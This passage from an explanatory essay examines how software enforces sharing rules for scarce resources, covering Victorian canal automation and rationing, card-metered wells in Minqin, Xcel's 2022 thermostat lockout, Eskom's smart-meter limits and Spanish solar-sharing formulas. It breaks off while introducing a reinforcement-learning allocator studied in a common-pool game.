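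An optimiser could also reschedule the orders. Lang, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Rigid-profile input scheduling under constrained dynamics with a water network application*, simulated 20 orders on a channel modelled on a real one in Australia. The requested times would have pushed water levels outside their limits. The optimiser could start each order up to three hours early or late, and it scored the inconvenience to a farmer as 0.01 times the square of the shift in minutes. Moving one farmer by two hours scores 144, while moving two farmers by an hour each scores 72 in total, so the optimiser tends to spread the shifts among farmers. It found a schedule that kept levels within the limits, but when the researchers checked it with a more detailed model, there were slight breaches in two stretches.

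The formula was the same for every farmer. It gave a farmer whose seedlings would die in the afternoon heat no priority over one watering pasture, because nobody had entered the difference into the software.

### How a gate holds the water level

The gates divide a channel into stretches called pools. Water runs onto the farms by gravity, so the level in each pool has to stay high enough to feed the outlets. Heyden, Pates and Rantzer (2022), in *A Structured Optimal Controller for Irrigation Networks*, use a simple equation for one pool, which can be written like this:

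next level = present level + b × (inflow τ minutes ago) − c × (outflow to the next pool + water taken by farms)

The delay τ is the time water takes to travel from the upstream gate to the far end of the pool, where most outlets are. The coefficients b and c convert flow into a change in water level. They are smaller for a large pool because the same volume spreads over a wider surface.

Suppose a pool has a surface of 20,000 square metres and a delay of 10 minutes. A farm starts taking 10 cubic metres a minute, which is 14.4 megalitres a day. The level falls by 10 / 20,000 metres, or half a millimetre, every minute. If the upstream gate immediately releases an extra 10 cubic metres a minute, that water arrives 10 minutes later, when the level is 5 millimetres low. The level then stays there because inflow and outflow match.

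To correct this, the gate also responds to the measured level, a method engineers call feedback. If it adds 0.2 cubic metres a minute for each millimetre of shortfall, it adds 1 cubic metre a minute at first and less as the pool recovers, replacing the missing 100 cubic metres over several hours.

Feedback alone would work less well. With the same setting but no advance notice of the order, the gate would supply the full 10 cubic metres a minute only once the level had dropped 5 centimetres. A second farm of the same size would double the drop to 10 centimetres, the most that Mareels and colleagues consider acceptable. Controllers therefore usually add a term that grows while the shortfall lasts, and Total Channel Control also passes known orders upstream in advance (feedforward).

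When a gate lets more water into its pool, it lowers the pool above, so the next gate upstream has to open too, and so on to the source. Each gate exchanges data by radio only with its neighbours. Mareels and colleagues simulated eight pools over nine days, including a rainstorm and a farmer who refused water he had ordered. Automatic control kept water levels within limits 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when staff set the gates once a day.

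The simulation also showed that automation changes who runs short. Under manual operation, the pools near the tail had the worst service, as on many of Nepal's state-run canals. Under automatic control, only the first pool missed its target, because the gates pass every shortage up the channel. The control formula gives tail-end farmers this protection without their having to bargain over labour. But the simulated demand was well below the channel's capacity, and according to the paper, automation adds no capacity.

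### The 2025 rationing

On 5 March 2025, Goulburn-Murray Water began rationing deliveries around Boort, Dingee and Calivil, in the west of the district, for the first time in over 15 years. There was plenty of water in storage after two wet years. But a dry spring and autumn had raised demand beyond what the channels could carry (Goulburn-Murray Water, 2025).

The corporation's board wrote the rule for when orders exceed capacity, under the state's Water Act and within directions from the minister. Staff may delay orders, bring them forward or reduce them. They divide the channel's capacity by "delivery share", a right to a certain flow at a certain outlet, for which farmers pay a yearly charge. It is separate from the farmer's water allocation, so a farmer can have water in her account but be unable to get it to her field.

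Goulburn-Murray Water's *Rationing cycle explanation* gives the formula for how much water a farmer can order. In a 10-day cycle at 120 per cent, each megalitre a day of delivery share allows an order of 10 × 1.2 = 12 megalitres. A farmer with a share of 2 at one outlet and 1 at another may order 24 megalitres at the first and 12 at the second. If her crop at the first outlet needs 30 megalitres, she can't make up the difference with her unused allowance at the second. She has to apply to move some of her delivery share, and staff have to check that the channel can carry the extra water.

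The ordering system, WaterLINE, blocked orders and changes that broke the ration rules. Goulburn-Murray Water says it switched on these restrictions so that everyone followed the same rules. The ration followed payment fairly closely, but not need. The link to payment resembles the match between benefits and contributions that Cox and colleagues found in most successful groups. The Loddon Herald reported that about 370 irrigators were affected and quoted two who complained that transferring separate delivery shares had caused "enormous frustration".

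People could still change the arrangement. Tony Sawers, a large irrigator, proposed letting farmers who also owned rights to water from the Loddon river use that water on top of their ration. The software could not assess such a proposal. Staff checked that it would not harm other customers, and agreed to it.

After almost two months of rationing, 33 of about 380 affected customers answered a survey. Nearly all reported serious disruption, and some thought the ration was unfair to small farms or to particular areas. People with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Goulburn-Murray Water promised clearer information and simpler forms, and began to review whether to ration water by farm instead of by outlet. Irrigators could advise on the review through a customer committee, but the board would make the decision.

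Goulburn-Murray Water's *Frequently asked questions*, updated in January 2026, credits well-timed rain and careful planning with avoiding rationing the following spring. Winter works had improved part of the main channel, but a bottleneck remained further down.

### Fluctuating flows and silted channels

Long before the rationing, several farmers had told Stock & Land, a farming newspaper, that supply from the automated channels was erratic. Murray Haw, a mixed farmer, described flows that swung from 10 megalitres a day to nothing within four days. He said gates would open and empty a whole pool, which could take half a day to refill. Another farmer measured a 40 per cent change in flow over 20 hours. Laurie Maxted complained that the system was "taking all the water to the bottom". The control formula should do roughly that, but a farmer near the top may well experience it as a fault.

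The farmers said new meters cost 30,000 to 50,000 Australian dollars each and kept breaking down. Rats and ants got into the control boxes and destroyed the wiring. Maxted said the old Dethridge wheels, which measured water by turning in the flow, could have been recalibrated for a few hundred dollars. Ken Pattison said irrigators had no idea what Goulburn-Murray Water was paying Rubicon for maintenance, although they feared having to bear the cost. Farmers had never seen the contract's terms, so they could hardly question it in Bovens's sense.

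Goulburn-Murray Water had switched some channels from automatic to manual operation. Its managing director, Pat Lennon, said this was normal while staff tuned the software, and that the complex hydraulics took time to get right. Rubicon referred the newspaper's questions to him.

Silt caused a different problem. Farmers around Koyuga told Stock & Land that some channels had not been cleared in more than 60 years and held up to two metres of mud. One said his flow had fallen from 12 megalitres a day to about 9 because the new system ran the channel at a lower level. Even a fully open gate can deliver too little water if the channel behind it is half full of silt. The programme paid for new gates and meters, but clearing the channels depended on Goulburn-Murray Water's small maintenance budget.

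Staff used to compensate for some of these defects by hand. Tim Cummins & Associates' *Goulburn-Murray Water Connections Project Reset Community Consultation* (2016) explains that some outlets were badly placed or set at the wrong height. The water bailiffs who ran the channels would raise the water level so that the farms these outlets supplied still got their water. Automated main channels run as low as possible to reduce leakage, so these farms are worse off unless somebody tells the engineers about them.

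The newspaper reports rely on accounts from a handful of farmers, and neither includes water-level records. But Strecker and Cantoni (2025), engineers who work with Rubicon, describe similar trouble on the Boort section of the main channel in *Decentralized water-level balancing for irrigation channels in storage critical operations*. They report that operators set most gates by hand and had to intervene often. Some pools ran too high while others ran too low, so service was uneven along the channel. Full automation was impractical because staff could change the inflow at the top only a few times a day and had to order water from the river several days ahead.

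Strecker and Cantoni tested a different formula on seven pools for a week in May 2025. Each gate compared the shortfall in the pool above with the shortfall in the pool below, and adjusted the flow until the two matched. If one pool is 12 centimetres low and an equally large neighbour is 4 centimetres low, both end up 8 centimetres low. During the test, the differences mostly stayed within 5 centimetres. The channel's water shortage was up to twice as large as in three comparison weeks, yet the worst drops in the first and fourth pools were smaller.

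The engineers gave each pool a weight, based partly on how much room it had and partly on its priority. The fifth pool had a weight of 1.43 and the seventh 0.7, so whenever the fifth was 7 centimetres low, the formula's target for the seventh was about 14 centimetres low. There may be good technical reasons for this, but the weights also determine whose outlet loses pressure first, and a farmer on the seventh pool could object to them only if she knew about them.

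### A two-billion-dollar programme changes course

The gates were part of the $2 billion Connections Project. The state and federal governments and Melbourne's urban water users paid for it. In return, the project had to save 429 gigalitres of water (a gigalitre is 1,000 megalitres), mainly for the environment. It replaced meters, automated the main channels and aimed to close many of the smaller ones.

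GHD's *Goulburn-Murray Water Connections Project Stage 2* (2015), a review for the federal government, concluded that the second stage would miss its June 2018 deadline and exceed its budget of about 1 billion dollars. Planners had assumed during a long drought that farmers would give up 45 per cent of the delivery shares away from the main channels and leave irrigation, and that a single meeting with each landowner would be enough to reach an agreement. Most of the farmers who were expected to leave stayed, and agreements came too slowly. Automating the main channels had been easier because Goulburn-Murray Water owned them.

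An independent auditor checked the water savings every year, but the state sometimes transferred water rights to the federal government up to 12 months before the audit, when the savings were still unconfirmed. By mid-2016 the second stage had produced less than a sixth of its planned savings. The table uses the figures that officials showed farmers that June. Costs include some planning, overheads and special projects, and the last column divides cost by savings.

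| Second-stage works | Water saved (gigalitres) | Cost (million dollars) | Dollars per megalitre saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 32 (actual) | 360 | 11,250 |
| Committed | 62 (target) | 362.5 | 5,850 |
| Not yet committed | 110 (target) | 349 | 3,170 |

The remaining works would have to save water at less than a third of the cost so far. Some early spending may have prepared for later savings, but the plan still looks optimistic.

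Part of the saving also came from giving some farmers less water. Small farmers with old meters were receiving an estimated 6 to 8 per cent more water than they paid for. Accurate meters removed this excess, which counted as a saving even though no leak was stopped. However, the state agreed to return the irrigators' share of the recovered water to them, in proportion to their delivery shares.

GHD recommended a "reset", and officials prepared four options. In June 2016, 302 people attended sessions in five towns. The first two options favoured channels with many commercial farms or farmers who used a lot of water. The third replaced every meter, and nearly everyone disliked it because many of the meters would never be used. The fourth treated each channel separately, drawing on local knowledge. Staff could close a channel and connect its farms another way, automate it, both automate and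 repair it, or leave it alone.

Across the ten workshops, only three discussion tables preferred an option other than the fourth. The organisers were not asking for a vote, and they had already told participants that officials favoured the fourth option. Some farmers wanted a fifth option, finishing the original plan with more money, but the governments had refused to pay. Haw, who sat on the project's advisory committee, objected that the committee had seen no cost estimates for the options.

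The consultation nevertheless gave farmers some influence. Earlier meetings had helped shape the options, and the preferred plan gave individual farmers a way to explain what their channel needed. But the consultation came after most of the main channels had been automated, so farmers were mainly advising on what to do with the rest.

### Minqin's card-operated wells

Minqin is an oasis in Gansu province, at the dry end of the Shiyang river, and its farmers rely heavily on groundwater. Its wells have card-operated meters. A farmer holds the card to a box at the well, the pump starts, and the meter deducts the water from the balance. When the balance reaches zero, the pump stops, so enforcing the limit doesn't depend on inspectors catching farmers or on fines large enough to outweigh the profit from an extra watering.

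People still have to decide how to divide the quota. Groups of farmers share wells in Minqin, as Eefje Aarnoudse and colleagues described in a 2012 study of the county's groundwater institutions. Suppose ten households share a well with a quota of 60,000 cubic metres. The meter can stop the pump at that limit, but it can't settle whether each household should get 6,000 or a family with more land should get more. If the first households to irrigate use too much, those at the end of the rota lose their last watering. A village association that divides the quota, records each turn and settles quarrels would prevent this, much as a canal group does in Nepal.

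Card meters can also charge more for water above set volumes instead of cutting farmers off, as they do in Guazhou, another county in Gansu. If an extra 500 cubic metres would save a crop worth 2,000 yuan, a farmer there might pay 300 yuan for it. Under a strict quota, he couldn't buy it. A quota limits total pumping more reliably and prevents richer farmers from buying their way past the limit, but it also blocks the extra watering that would be worth most.

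Card meters leave some ways around the limit. A farmer might borrow a neighbour's card, bypass the meter or use an unmetered well. Borrowing does little harm if the neighbour would have left the water in the ground, and an authority could make it legal by letting households trade their quotas. Bypassing the meter is worse, because the official records would then understate pumping.

The card meters' effect on the aquifer is hard to isolate because the government also closed wells, reduced the irrigated area and sent more river water to Minqin under a river basin plan that began in 2007. Each of these measures would lower pumping even without the meters. A fair test would compare wells with and without the cut-off under the same quota, and check the meter readings against water levels or electricity records.

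### Warnings, mercy and appeal

Victoria still relies on people to deal with most overuse. Goulburn-Murray Water's *Helping you ensure you only use water you're authorised to take* tells customers to expect a phone call or letter first, and says that most cases are unintentional. Customers who don't correct their balance may face restricted access, a fine or prosecution. Water corporations across the state took 2,544 enforcement actions in 2024–25, according to the Victorian Government. Of these, 2,361 (93 per cent) were advisory or warning letters and 55 were fines.

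Courts can be lenient too. The Riverine Herald's *Yambuna farmer charged with water theft* reports that a woman took 44.9 megalitres without authorisation and let her pump licence lapse. She had corrected her water account by the time of the hearing. The magistrate ordered her to pay $1,767.80 in costs and recorded no conviction.

A pump that stops at the quota would have prevented her offence and spared her a court appearance. Automatic limits also apply equally to powerful farmers, provided nobody can override them for a friend.

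But a cut-off has no equivalent of a warning letter. It is the same for a careless farmer as for a dishonest one, and the same the first time as the tenth, so penalties can no longer start small. An alert at 80 per cent of the quota would help the careless farmer, but not one whose crop needs more water than the quota allows. A guard might have let her finish watering the row, the kind of leniency that the Mula study defended.

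Mistakes also become more harmful to the farmer. If a meter reads 10 per cent too high, a pump with a quota of 6,000 cubic metres stops after about 5,450. If the penalty were a fine, she could water her crop first and dispute the reading afterwards. With a cut-off, she loses the water at once and has to persuade somebody to restore it before the crop dies.

Ordinary complaints procedures are too slow for canals run by software. In the Goulburn-Murray district, a farmer who doubts her meter can ask for a test. Goulburn-Murray Water has 10 business days to arrange it and another 5 after the test to report the result, so she can wait three weeks, or two full rationing cycles. She pays for the test if the meter is correct. The corporation can also suspend a customer's access to the ordering system over an unpaid fee. A farmer who can't open her own gate could then lose her water while disputing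 the bill.

A small overdraft would let farmers keep watering while somebody tested the meter. For example, a well with a quota of 60,000 cubic metres could pump another 3,000, and the machine could deduct any real excess from the next year's quota. The authority would have to set quotas slightly lower to allow for this, because almost every well might use its overdraft in a dry year.

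## Electricity in short supply: remote control of household demand

A canal can run a few centimetres low for several hours while its gates respond, but a power grid has to correct a shortage much faster. Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. If customers use more, the generators slow down, and if the gap persists, equipment shuts off to avoid damage and the failure can spread. Batteries and reserve plants cover some gaps, but when they run out, some customers have to use less electricity within minutes.

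Power companies can now reduce a household's electricity use remotely, by adjusting its thermostat or limiting the current through its meter. Some thermostats learn what temperatures a household likes, but people at the power company or grid operator set the rules for who uses less, and the software carries them out.

### Three ways to share a shortage

*Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, describes the main options. A power company can charge more when power is scarce, which spares people who can afford to pay. It can cut off one area after another in rolling blackouts, which affect everyone in the area, including people who were using very little. Or it can pay customers to let it turn down their appliances. A 2025 assessment found that paid reductions and similar measures could meet about 6.5 per cent of peak demand in the organised US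 wholesale markets.

Saving a given amount of power by turning appliances down takes many more homes than a blackout does. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a thermostat programme in Ontario, Canada. During the programme's events in 2024, the average home would have used 1.84 kilowatts, and the programme reduced this by 0.59. Cutting off a district of 10,000 such homes would save 18,400 kilowatts. To save the same amount with thermostats, a grid operator would need 18,400 / 0.59, or about 31,200 homes, so roughly three homes would get a little warmer for each one that kept its power.

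The average saving of 0.59 kilowatts already includes homes that overrode the adjustment. Suppose a quarter of the homes did so and saved nothing. The rest then saved 0.59 / 0.75 = 0.787 kilowatts each. At that rate, about 23,400 homes would be enough if nobody could override, which is why a lock appeals to a company facing an emergency.

The Ontario programme also cools homes in advance, which adds 0.55 kilowatts per home in the hour before an event. For 31,200 homes, that comes to 17 megawatts, nearly as much as the whole district uses. Cooling in advance therefore makes sense only if the operator can predict the shortage.

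### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures around Denver above 90°F (32°C), the power company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers in a programme called AC Rewards, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The customers could not turn up their air conditioning for hours. Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's house, could not move the setting from 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

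Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an adjustment. If each thermostat saved as much power as those in Ontario did without overrides, 22,000 thermostats would save about 17 megawatts, as much as 9,400 homes use. The actual saving may have been quite different, since Colorado's homes and weather differ from Ontario's.

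Customers received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year afterwards. Xcel had called 15 events in the summer of 2020. Each lasted four or six hours and raised the thermostat setting by 4°F. At that rate, the annual payment comes to about $1.67 an event.

Customers could normally override an adjustment, but the contract let Xcel Energy lock their thermostats during an "energy emergency", as Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reported. Under a 2019 version of the contract for Minnesota, which Xcel filed with a regulator, the company could impose a mandatory event only after the regional grid coordinator had issued a formal alert that a supplier could no longer meet its customers' expected needs. That condition is fairly narrow, and Xcel could not issue the alert itself.

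Xcel could change the programme's terms at any time, and customers had to check a website or call to find out whether it had. It could also remove customers who used the override too often. Customers who left within a year could not rejoin for twelve months, and those who had received a free thermostat might have to pay for it if they left within two years.

Regulators can push companies towards stricter terms. South Dakota's regulator asked why customers should receive a rebate if they could opt out of an event. Xcel Energy replied that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option or remove them from the programme.

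Xcel had reason to expect complaints. Consultants who evaluated the Colorado programme in 2021 found that most new members expected advance notice of events through the thermostat's app or by email. But Xcel gave notice only through the app, and relatively few people remembered seeing it. The consultants suggested emails or texts, and advised Xcel to promote customers' control over their devices in its marketing. Xcel promised better communication about events in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), published four months before the lockout.

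The evaluation also suggests some caution about reports of discomfort. When the consultants surveyed members on a day without an event, nearly half still said the comfort of their home had changed. Of all the members surveyed, 90 per cent expected to stay in the programme, but none had yet experienced a lock.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout by saying that customers had chosen to join and that a short period of discomfort helped everyone. In a follow-up report by Denver7, he promised to look for ways to communicate better but said there could be more events if the heat continued. Thomas Nunley said that Xcel had locked his thermostat although he had never signed up. When he phoned, no supervisor was available, and more than a week later nobody had called him back. A helpline like this does not make a company accountable in Bovens's sense.

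It is unclear whether Colorado's utility regulator investigated the lockout. Xcel Energy's next public report on its energy-saving programmes, the *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), lists more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants that year but does not mention the lockout.

By August 2026, Xcel Energy promised on its enrolment page that members could "opt out of any event, any time". Its payments in Colorado had not changed. If the contract now includes the same promise, Xcel has given up the lock, but an enrolment page is weaker evidence than a contract. A page for owners of Google Nest thermostats contains a similar promise, that "you will always remain in control", but also a warning that Xcel may call critical events at any time of day.

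On 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) also asked all its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m., almost the same setting it had imposed on Talarico. The need for such measures may well grow. O'Connor reports that Xcel recently projected a shortage of generating capacity and plans to meet it partly with programmes of this kind.

### Ontario keeps the override

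Ontario's programme, Peak Perks, offers a useful comparison because its members can always override. Events take place on weekday afternoons, last up to three hours and raise the setting by up to 2°C, according to Peak Perks. A member can opt out from a phone or simply by changing the thermostat. Members received $75 for joining and $20 for staying another year. The programme had more than 200,000 participants by the end of 2024, as IESO's *Exceptional Program Performance Drives 2024 Energy Efficiency Savings Results* (2026) reports. (IESO is the public body that operates the province's grid.)

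To measure the savings, Huston and colleagues randomly divided members who had agreed to share their meter data into two groups. One group's thermostats were adjusted in June and August 2024, and the other's in July and September. Over nine events, the adjustments reduced a home's electricity use by 32 per cent on average. Across the whole programme, the reduction averaged about 82 megawatts and reached 101 megawatts in the best event.

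Between 14 and 33 per cent of participants overrode each event, and more did so in hotter weather. This is a weakness, since reducing demand matters most on hot days. But the savings per home were still larger on hot days, at 0.69 kilowatts at almost 32°C, compared with 0.44 at 23°C. Air conditioners use more power in the heat, so each home that doesn't override saves more.

In a survey, more than half of respondents said events had little or no effect on their comfort. Blonz et al. (2025) ran a randomised study of thermostats that automatically cut air conditioning during the hours when electricity was most expensive. People seldom overrode the feature, even when it made them uncomfortable.

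There is some evidence that people cooperate in emergencies too. A press release about ecobee thermostats, carried by Business Wire in February 2026, describes 11 events needed to keep the grid reliable in areas run by US grid operators. On average, 73 per cent of homeowners took part, and each device cut demand by 0.65 kilowatts. The figures come from a company that sells a service, so they may be flattering.

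Ontario's experience shows why such figures need checking. The contractor that ran the events calculated its reported savings from how long the air conditioners ran, assuming that each drew 3.5 kilowatts. Huston and colleagues measured the savings at the electricity meter and found that they were only 60 per cent as large on average. Part of the gap may come from people who turned on fans when their air conditioning was turned down. In 2024 the programme also cost the grid operator more than twice what it was worth, although much of the cost was for recruiting members who may stay for years.

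These figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to keep the override. Suppose a third of Xcel's members would have overridden the event in August 2022 and saved no electricity. Xcel would then have needed 33,000 members instead of 22,000 to save as much as it did with the lock. The extra 11,000 would have cost $1.1 million in joining credits and $275,000 a year afterwards. Xcel had budgeted about $9.5 million for rebates in its household programmes that year, so this would have been expensive but affordable. However, it could not have recruited 11,000 people on the afternoon of the outage, so it would have had to decide beforehand that the override was worth paying for.

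### South Africa limits the meter

South Africa's state-owned power company, Eskom, had to ration electricity for years through rolling blackouts, which it calls load shedding. In 2023 it tried a milder method in parts of Johannesburg, using smart meters to limit each home to a small amount of power instead of cutting off its supply.

Molisane, a senior official, and Gordhan, the minister then responsible for Eskom, explained the method in a reply to parliament. An hour before load shedding was due, households received a message telling them to reduce their use from a maximum of 60 or 80 amps to 10. At 230 volts, 10 amps is 2,300 watts. A family using 400 watts for its refrigerator, lights, television and internet router stays well below that limit but exceeds it when it turns on a 2,000-watt kettle. A household over the limit had four chances to reduce its use before the meter switched the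 power off for 30 minutes.

The warnings make this system gentler than the one in Minqin, where pumps stop when the quota runs out. A half-hour power cut is also a mild penalty where the alternative was a blackout of two hours or more.

Singh (2024), in *AMI Deployment at Eskom*, reports that 5,162 meters received the command and that demand fell by 15.3 megawatts on average. That is almost 3 kilowatts a home, five times the saving in Ontario. The trial included winter evenings, when many households heat water and rooms with electricity, so there was more to turn off. Some of the saving may also have come from homes that exceeded the limit and lost power altogether.

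The results for single substations are less consistent. On 23 June 2023, demand at the Paulshof substation dropped 63 per cent, from 20.8 megawatts to 7.7. Singh also gives a drop of about 45 per cent for the same substation, perhaps from another day. Neither figure comes from a comparison with similar homes that had no limit. Demand at Paulshof rose to a new peak of 30 megawatts once the limit ended, presumably as people turned their water heaters back on, so the limit only moved some of the shortage to later in the evening.

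Eskom chose areas such as Fourways, Lonehill and Dainfern Valley because they already had smart meters. These are mostly well-off suburbs, so the people who could keep their lights on were generally not the poorest. Households without smart meters still faced the full blackout. Eskom later extended the scheme to Riverside View, according to Daily Investor's *Eskom expands plan to control electricity to your home*.

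Unlike Xcel's customers, households do not seem to have signed up individually. Eskom told parliament that it knew of no complaints about remote control and that participants were receiving the programme "very well". It added that the purpose was not to control customers' use remotely, which is hard to reconcile with a meter that switches a home off after four warnings. Most people would probably still prefer the limit to a blackout, but an independent survey would be better evidence than the company's impression.

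### From national shortage to local cuts

Eskom no longer needs the limit for its original purpose. By November 2026 South Africa had gone more than 550 days without load shedding, and Eskom had about 4,274 megawatts to spare, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

But Eskom still cuts off some areas to protect local equipment, which it calls load reduction. Illegal connections and tampered meters can overload a transformer even when the country has plenty of power. At its height, load reduction affected 1.69 million customers. The electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, told parliament in March 2026 that load reduction punished people who followed the rules along with those who did not. He said smart meters would let Eskom disconnect single households or limit their supply, instead of cutting off whole communities.

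This is a good argument on grounds of fairness, because a blackout cuts off a family that pays along with a neighbour who has bypassed the meter, whereas Eskom can often tell them apart with smart meters. But the same technology gives Eskom much more power over each household. Singh lists functions that limit non-paying customers selectively or reduce a home's limit to zero, and others that spare hospitals, schools and people with special needs. A household therefore needs a way to contest its classification, especially if a faulty meter makes it appear to be stealing electricity.

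Some people can't easily pay, either. SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026) reports that only about 27 per cent of the 2.1 million households that qualify for free basic electricity have registered for it. If households get smart meters before they get the free allowance, Eskom will be enforcing payment against some families that are entitled to free power.

Residents have resisted the meters. Moyo (2026), in *Eskom smart meters target load-reduction hotspots*, reports that intimidation, safety incidents and work stoppages had delayed more than 122,000 installations by October. Eskom had installed 517,872 meters in the affected areas, about 90 per cent of its target. Organised criminals who sell stolen electricity also want to keep meters out, so resistance does not always mean that residents think the rule is unfair.

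The government has also negotiated. Ramokgopa described meetings in places such as Tzaneen and Sandfontein, where residents agreed to remove illegal connections and accept the meters. Load reduction has since ended in several areas. These agreements gave residents some influence over how the government introduced the programme, though apparently not over the limits the meters can impose.

By mid-November 2026 load reduction affected 102,551 customers, 94 per cent fewer than at its height. Smart meters can account for only part of this drop, because at most a third of the roughly 1.6 million customers who had their normal supply back can have received one of the new meters. Eskom has also strengthened the network, and it aims to end load reduction by March 2027.

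### Neighbours who agree their own formula

Members of some energy communities in Spain and France decide for themselves how to share electricity. They take power from the same solar panels, often on the roof of an apartment block or a school, and software allocates a share of the output to each member's bill. The calculation is simple arithmetic and needs no AI.

In Spain, Royal Decree 244/2019 requires all members of a group that shares solar panels to sign the same agreement on how to divide the power. They send the agreement to the company that runs the local network, which multiplies each hour's output by each member's coefficient to get that member's share. Members can base the coefficients on what each paid for the panels, on the maximum power in each member's supply contract, or on anything else they agree, as long as the coefficients add up to one. If they submit no agreement, the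 company divides the output in proportion to contracted power. A 2021 amendment allowed different coefficients for different hours, but members still had to set them in advance.

In France, members join a legal body that gives the network company a formula for dividing the power. If the body gives no formula, the company divides the power according to how much each member is using at the time.

The choice matters even for three members. Suppose the panels produce 12 kilowatt-hours in one hour. A retired woman uses 6, a bakery uses 8, and a couple who are out at work use 1. Power from the grid costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and surplus solar power earns 5 cents. The table shows how many cents each member gains from the panels in that hour.

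| Member | Equal fixed shares | Shares in proportion to use | Equal shares, with surplus sold to neighbours at 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired woman | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| Bakery | 80 | 128 | 96 |
| Couple at work | 35 | 16 | 56 |
| Total | 195 | 240 | 240 |

With equal fixed shares, each member gets 4 kilowatt-hours. The couple use only 1 and export the other 3 at a low price, while their neighbours buy power at the full price. Sharing in proportion to use avoids this waste, but the couple then gain less than half as much, even though they may have paid a third of the cost of the panels. If they sell their surplus to the neighbours instead, everyone gains more than under equal fixed shares.

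The last two columns have the same total, so an optimiser that maximised the total would have no basis for choosing between them, and the members have to choose. The bakery would prefer sharing by use. In Spain, the couple could refuse to sign, which gives them the bargaining power that the brushwood dam gave the downstream farmer in Nepal. But with coefficients set in advance, the software can't pass on a surplus as it arises. The members could approximate this by giving the couple a small share during working hours and a larger one at weekends.

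Requiring every signature also makes the formula hard to change. If the couple start working from home and want a new division, any neighbour can block it. Majority voting would make changes easier, but the bakery and the retired woman could then outvote the couple.

Little evidence seems to have been published on how often members quarrel over these formulas. Even if few disputes were recorded, the formulas could still be unfair, because people who dislike one can decline to join and never appear in the records. A better test would be to follow communities for several years and record who asked for a change, who got one and who left.

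### Consent and a say in the rule

Unlike the Spanish neighbours, who agree on the rule itself, Xcel's members agreed to a contract. Romine's defence rests on that contract and is somewhat persuasive. Joining AC Rewards was voluntary, members received money, and a household that disliked the terms could leave. Requiring 22,000 people to vote before each event would be absurd when a power station has just failed.

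But consent at sign-up is meaningful only to the extent that people understand what they are agreeing to. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat, and he thought an "energy emergency" meant a danger to life, such as a wildfire, rather than a power shortage. One person's consent also binds everyone in the home, including guests, children and partners who never saw the terms. If a company can change the terms whenever it likes, customers who accepted the earlier version have not really agreed to the later one.

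Being able to leave is also a weak substitute for having a say in the rules. Suppose that most members would accept a lock of two hours but not of six. They can leave, but they can't propose the two-hour limit. If 2,000 leave, Xcel learns that they were unhappy but not necessarily why. Under Ostrom's principle of collective choice, members could change the limit and stay.

An override gives members some influence during the event. Someone who is ill or caring for a baby can refuse without persuading anyone, and the company can see from the rate of refusals when it has gone too far. But an override creates the same temptation as the farmers' shared pond, since one home that opts out makes no noticeable difference to the grid. In Ontario at least two-thirds stayed in anyway, although nobody could punish them for leaving. Removing people who override too often may discourage abuse, but it also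 penalises those who most need cooling.

The company and members could agree on a thermostat lock in advance and still protect the people it would harm. Thermostats measure temperature, so the software could release any home that reaches, say, 82°F (28°C), before it gets to 88°F. Households with a medical need could register for an exemption. Before each summer, an elected panel of members could set the release temperature and the maximum length of a lock. Afterwards, the panel could question the company about every lock it used.

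## Experiments in which an AI shares out a common pool

In the systems described so far, from Victoria's canal gates to Ontario's thermostats, people wrote the sharing rule and software carried it out. Researchers at Google DeepMind have let a learning program devise the rule, though only in online games that strangers played for small sums of money. But a game lets researchers test several rules on the same pool, dozens of times each, which no water agency could do.

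### A field of flowers

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) recruited players online and put them in groups of four. Each group shared a pool of up to 200 units, which the players saw as flowers in a field. Every round, a "manager" divided the flowers among the four players. Each player kept some, which earned them money, and returned the rest. The returned flowers grew by 40 per cent before the next round, but the pool could not exceed 200 or recover from zero. Most games lasted 40 rounds, though players did not know this in advance.

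If the manager divides all 200 flowers equally, each player gets 50. If each then returns 36, the pool receives 144 × 1.4 = 201.6 and is full again. Each player has earned 14 flowers, and the group can repeat this indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 earns 36 more that round, but the pool falls to 108 × 1.4 = 151.2.

What that player receives next depends on the manager's rule. The researchers wrote three simple ones from this formula:

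share = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (own return / everyone's returns)

The number w sets how equal the division is. The table shows how many flowers each player gets in the round after one player keeps everything.

| Rule | Player who kept everything | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 18.9 | 44.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 0 | 50.4 |

A player who keeps everything loses little under the equal rule, but under the proportional rule one such round shuts them out for good, because they receive no flowers afterwards and so have none to return.

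### Training on simulated players

A learning program needs far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They first collected 537 games that people played under various rules. They then trained neural networks to predict how much a person would return, given the offers to all four players, their previous returns and the size of the pool. The networks could also use information from earlier rounds.

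The allocator learned by playing against these networks. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that raise a score. The score was the total number of flowers the four players kept over the whole game, with no credit for equality or for keeping every player in. Each round, the program received the size of the pool and the previous offers and returns, then set five shares, one for each player and one to leave in the field.

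The simulated players' games closely matched those of new human groups in earnings, inequality and how long the pool lasted. They also predicted the results of a rule that nobody had played under in the training games.

### Earnings, inequality and survival

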